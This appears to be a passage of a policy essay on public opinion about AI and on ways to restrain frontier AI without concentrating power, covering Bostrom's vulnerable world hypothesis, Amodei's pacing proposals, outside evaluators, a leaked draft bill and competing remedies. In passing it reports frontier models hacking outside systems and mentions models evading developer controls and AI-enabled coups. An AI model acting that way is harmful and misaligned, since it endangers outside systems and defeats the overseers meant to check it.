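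Americans' attitudes toward AI may also be unusual. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* describes the United States as leading the AI race but not very optimistic about the technology, with 35 percent calling its present effect on society negative and 10 percent positive. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?* reviews mainly American and British surveys and warns against applying its findings elsewhere. China is the largest gap in the evidence, because its people hear about AI from their government, and most pollsters can't freely ask them about that government.

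### From worry to action

Both effects of distrust are on what people believe or support, and few people act on those views. Trippenbach and colleagues looked for what might move people to act in a message test on 20 and 21 October 2025. They campaign for the public to demand rules on AI, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. They had already argued before the test that talk of extinction doesn't work.

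The test used 18 messages, three on each theme. Each person answered 15 questions, each offering a choice of four messages, and so saw every message three or four times, alongside different alternatives. Because this method forces people to choose, it avoids respondents rating everything highly. But it only ranks the messages against one another, so existential risk, the theme in last place, might still have moved people more than no message would.

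Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, though it was fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about inequality also did badly, and people often picked them as the least persuasive. They did best among those aged 25 to 34. So attacking the rich and powerful may not be a good way to get people to act on AI, even though most Americans think AI companies want power for themselves. But none of the six themes was about executives or officials abusing AI, and a message about that might have done better.

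The test is also old for this subject. It took place nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, and extinction was a more abstract idea in 2025 than it is now.

Before the summer of 2026, voters who thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct were barely more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue. In the poll that Jain describes, 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely, and 25 percent thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues, which leaves 2 percent who thought so and did rank it. Six percent of all voters ranked AI that high, so the other 4 percent came from voters who did not think extinction likely. Allowing for rounding, about 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely put AI among their top two issues, compared with 5 percent of those who did not.

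## Whether AI can be restrained without concentrating power

Most Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards, but someone has to write and enforce them. Few people trust the companies to do this, and about two-thirds doubt that the government will do it properly. An authority strong enough to stop a rich company or a foreign army from training a model could also decide who else may have AI, and it might keep that power after the danger had passed. A weaker authority would be safer to live under, but companies could ignore it.

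### Bostrom's black ball

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument for a strong authority in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are useful, and gray ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people can't uninvent a technology once they have drawn it.

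In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. A government could have closed physics departments and confiscated batteries, but the secret would have got out, and somebody would have destroyed a city.

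Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

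Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If each tried once and a single success meant catastrophe, the police would have to miss no more than about 1 attempt in 76,000 to have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all.

No police force is that effective, so Bostrom describes the surveillance one might need. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts officers in "patriot monitoring stations", who can send a drone. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. Surveillance within countries wouldn't stop states from attacking one another, so he adds a form of global governance that could compel them not to.

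He does not recommend building any of this. He considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a vicious ideology captured a world government, its control might be permanent. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

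However, Bostrom argues that waiting for a clear threat could be fatal, since the system would take years to build and a black ball might leave only hours to respond. A government could build it early and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that this would make oppression more likely, because the system would be ready for whoever took power next. Thiel's greatest fear is that people will accept this risk in exchange for safety.

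The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that he had not yet seen data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also worried that laws based on extreme cases tend to be bad. His demand for data is reasonable, but a black ball could be a sudden break with the past that no trend would reveal.

For now, frontier AI is more like the real atomic bomb than the imaginary one that anyone could make in a kitchen. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialized chips in data centers that are hard to hide, so inspectors could monitor those buildings instead of everyone's home. But this may not last. If the cost of matching a given model fell by two-thirds every year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in five years. Inspectors would then have to monitor much smaller buildings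 too, or the restraint would lapse.

### Spreading AI as a defense

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, oppose limiting who may have powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that such limits are hard to enforce because the knowledge is widespread and costs keep falling. They also argue that limits would give a few companies great power over everyone else, and that if most of the world relied on two or three models, one flaw could cause trouble everywhere at once.

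They would rather make society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb attacks and recover from them. To stop fraudulent emails, for example, they would improve the filters that catch them, because a model that helps write an email can't detect whether the sender is honest. A country that relied on keeping AI away from criminals might neglect its filters, and then suffer badly when a model leaked.

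This is a good reply to anyone who wants to restrict AI because of fraud or ordinary hacking. It is a weaker reply to the threat of a new virus, because a terrorist could spread one faster than a country could make and distribute a vaccine. Resilience also does little against a swarm of agents that nobody controls, unless defenders have AI at least as good as the swarm's. And it takes time to build. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, but AI now does a growing share of the work of building new AI, which may leave defenders less time than they assumed. Even if resilience is the right remedy, someone may have to slow AI down to give defenders time to build it.

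### Amodei's three steps

Amodei proposed in September 2026 to slow AI in three steps, which need not happen in strict order.

The first proposal is for every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same kind of continuous access as employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), the evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this immediately.

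In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. They would need help from governments, because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and to have outsiders confirm that they have done so, but he does not want them to stop training models. His main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds even better AI. He returned to it at the end of November with five principles for a law, including "speed limits" on the process.

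A new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before working on its successor. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic had adopted a wait of only 14 days. The company also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but if investors like restraint, a company gives up less by slowing down than it appears to.

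Fourteen days is far less than Amodei wants the law to require, and competition is the obvious reason. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem in July. Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma would both prefer a slow race to a fast one, but each does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, so both speed up even if both leaders are frightened. That month 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the request and stressed that the employees were asking for preparation, not yet for a slowdown.

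### Who should set the pace?

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours of one another. Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown.

Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry set its own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, and that Anthropic will revise them when they get in its way. The six-week delay is slight evidence against the first claim, although Anthropic could also drop that promise.

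Karpf's best criticism is of the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. He asks who would pay the evaluators when Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If they earn a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn the same, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. He expects the evaluators' relationship with Anthropic to resemble that of Arthur Andersen with Enron, the energy company whose misleading accounts it approved as auditor until Enron collapsed in 2001.

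Legal power would help, but it is no guarantee. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from government supervisors when it failed in March 2023. The supervisors had the authority to force changes but were too slow to use it.

*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) proposes that the government make AI companies pay penalties large enough to threaten their existence when their products hack websites. Karpf predicts that companies would then slow themselves down. His answer depends on a government willing to enforce the rules, and the Trump administration has so far preferred to let the companies police themselves.

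Others objected to the agreement among companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. This suspicion has a precedent. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had used an agreement to cooperate on pollution controls to delay installing the controls. The companies settled without admitting guilt. AI companies could likewise use an agreement to slow AI development to delay safety work, unless someone outside the companies could see what they had agreed.

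Amodei also assumes that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous, so he wants democracies to slow down without losing their advantage. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also asks why Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant; without that control, winning the race would not protect them.

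### The accord and the leaked bill

Amodei's first step soon became part of an official document, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as self-regulation and reports that Amodei called it only "a start". On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A moral obligation is unlikely to restrain executives who dismiss safety warnings from their own staff.

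A binding law would have to give someone the power to block a model. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

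Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to turn into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it will accept. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

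The narrow wording would keep a president from using such a law to block a model for its politics. But it could also stop an official who thought a model had a 2 percent chance of killing millions and couldn't prove that the danger was imminent. It would probably be better to let officials act on weaker evidence, but only for a short time and with a quick appeal to a judge. Anthropic had a commercial reason to prefer the narrow version, and it had also recently experienced government retaliation.

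### Five remedies compared

The main proposals for restraining AI differ in whom they empower and in what they leave alone.

| Remedy | Who gains power | Who can check them | Danger mostly left untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The agency, and companies that already have licenses | Courts and legislators | Abuse of AI by the government that issues the licenses |
| Liability | Courts, insurers and people who can prove harm | Higher courts and legislators | Catastrophes that cost more than a company owns |
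| Published safety tests with outside audit | Auditors, and companies that may choose them | Rival auditors, journalists, any agency that can ban an auditor | Dangers that a company knows about and accepts |
| International treaty with inspection | Governments with the most computing power, and the inspectors | Other members, who can expose cheating or leave | What governments do to their own citizens with permitted AI |
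| General halt | Whoever enforces it and decides when it ends | Legislators, and voters where there are elections | Harm from models that already exist |

Under licensing, a company needs permission before it trains or releases a model. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide despite pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, mostly in other countries. But officials can also use licenses against their critics. In 1972 Richard Nixon told aides that the Washington Post would have serious problems renewing its television licenses. Some of his supporters later challenged the renewals, but the Post kept its stations. Anthropic would have found it much harder to refuse the Pentagon in February 2026 if it had needed a license for each new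 Claude model.

Liability concentrates power less than the other remedies because no official decides who may build AI. But it deters a company too little when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a release with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $50 billion to make the model safe, even though society would gain. Lawmakers can narrow this gap by requiring insurance. American nuclear plants, for example, must contribute to a shared fund of about $16 billion for accidents, though the worst accident might cost far more.

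Published tests with outside audits are the easiest remedy to pass, because companies already do some of this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest companies to disclose, for example, the document that sets out what their models may and may not do. By June 2026 even Amodei had written that such measures were "not enough". An auditor can tell the public that a model is dangerous, but without a regulator to enforce the auditor's findings, the company may release it anyway. After Enron, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect the auditors. Similar rules for AI would raise questions about Anthropic's deal with the consulting firm Accenture.

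A treaty is the best answer to Thiel's claim that only a world state could restrain AI. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. They destroyed almost 2,700, and each country let the other's inspectors stay outside one of its missile plants for 13 years. Neither gave up its sovereignty. Each could check the other because they were rivals of similar strength. Inspection also mattered. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and then ran an enormous secret weapons program. The missile treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of cheating, so such treaties may not last.

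Nobody yet has a proven way to inspect AI development closely. Inspectors can count the chips in a data center more easily than they can tell what the chips are computing. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, recommends that the US government use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways of verifying them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with American rules and later extending them into an international agreement. It argues that the American rules would also slow China, partly because the American models that Chinese companies benefit from would be less capable. That partly answers the fear that China would race ahead, although the effect would shrink as Chinese laboratories caught up.

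Halting all AI training above a certain size gives officials less room to play favorites than licensing does, because they don't have to judge which companies are trustworthy. Abuse would be more likely in the exceptions, such as one for military research, and in the decision to end the halt. A halt would also preserve the lead of whoever had the best models when it began. People usually think of a general halt as the most authoritarian remedy. That could be true of a permanent worldwide halt, which would need at least as much inspection as a treaty. Amodei calls stopping infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose its benefits.

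None of these remedies requires putting all the power in one place. One body could test models, another could block them, and a court could overrule both. Dividing power this way would slow decisions, which could be disastrous in an emergency. American federal judges can already act quickly by issuing a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days. An official could have a similar power to block a model for two weeks, after which the block would lapse unless a judge extended it. The official should not be able to renew the block, because American presidents have renewed their own emergency powers for decades.

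Separating these powers would do less to restrain AI that the government builds or buys for itself. Militaries and intelligence agencies would probably use the most dangerous systems in secret, and governments tend to exempt these agencies from the rules for companies. Anyone worried about AI-enabled coups should therefore want the auditors to inspect military models too, and to check them for loyalties to particular people.

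### People who distrust elites and fear AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

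The signers agree that a few companies should not make this decision for everyone. The requirement for public support appeals to people who distrust elites, and the requirement for scientific consensus to people who fear loss of control. But the signers would probably split over enforcement, because a lasting ban would need some agreement with China and Bannon has spent years attacking international institutions. They might also disagree about when to lift the ban, since scientists could reach a consensus that the public didn't believe, or the public could want the benefits before scientists thought the technology was safe.

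A statement organized by the Center for AI Safety on 18 November 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the company's decision that February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. They included Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

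This alliance is broader than the one of 2025 and agrees on less. Its members share little besides a judgment about Anthropic's conduct, and someone can think Anthropic hypocritical while believing that AI is nearly harmless. Tegmark wants superintelligence banned, while an accelerationist who signed presumably wants fewer rules. People could question motives here too, because the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Musk's xAI, which competes with Anthropic.

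Six days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the threat to humanity.

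Public Citizen has campaigned against corporate power since Ralph Nader founded it in 1971, yet in this case it is treating executives' warnings as evidence instead of marketing. The companies could tell the court that their leaders exaggerated, but that would support the claim that AI risk is a tool of elites, and standing by the warnings would help the plaintiffs. They will more likely argue that the danger is real but manageable, and that Congress should decide how to respond.

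The nonprofits can seek a halt to training in court, without a new agency or the president's support. A win would give one judge great power over a whole industry, though higher courts could reverse the decision and Congress could change the law. The ruling would not bind laboratories in China, and it might push some development into military programs. The plaintiffs could disagree about what to accept in a settlement. A group concerned mainly with corporate abuse might accept strong liability rules and consumer protections, while one that fears extinction would have little reason to let training resume.
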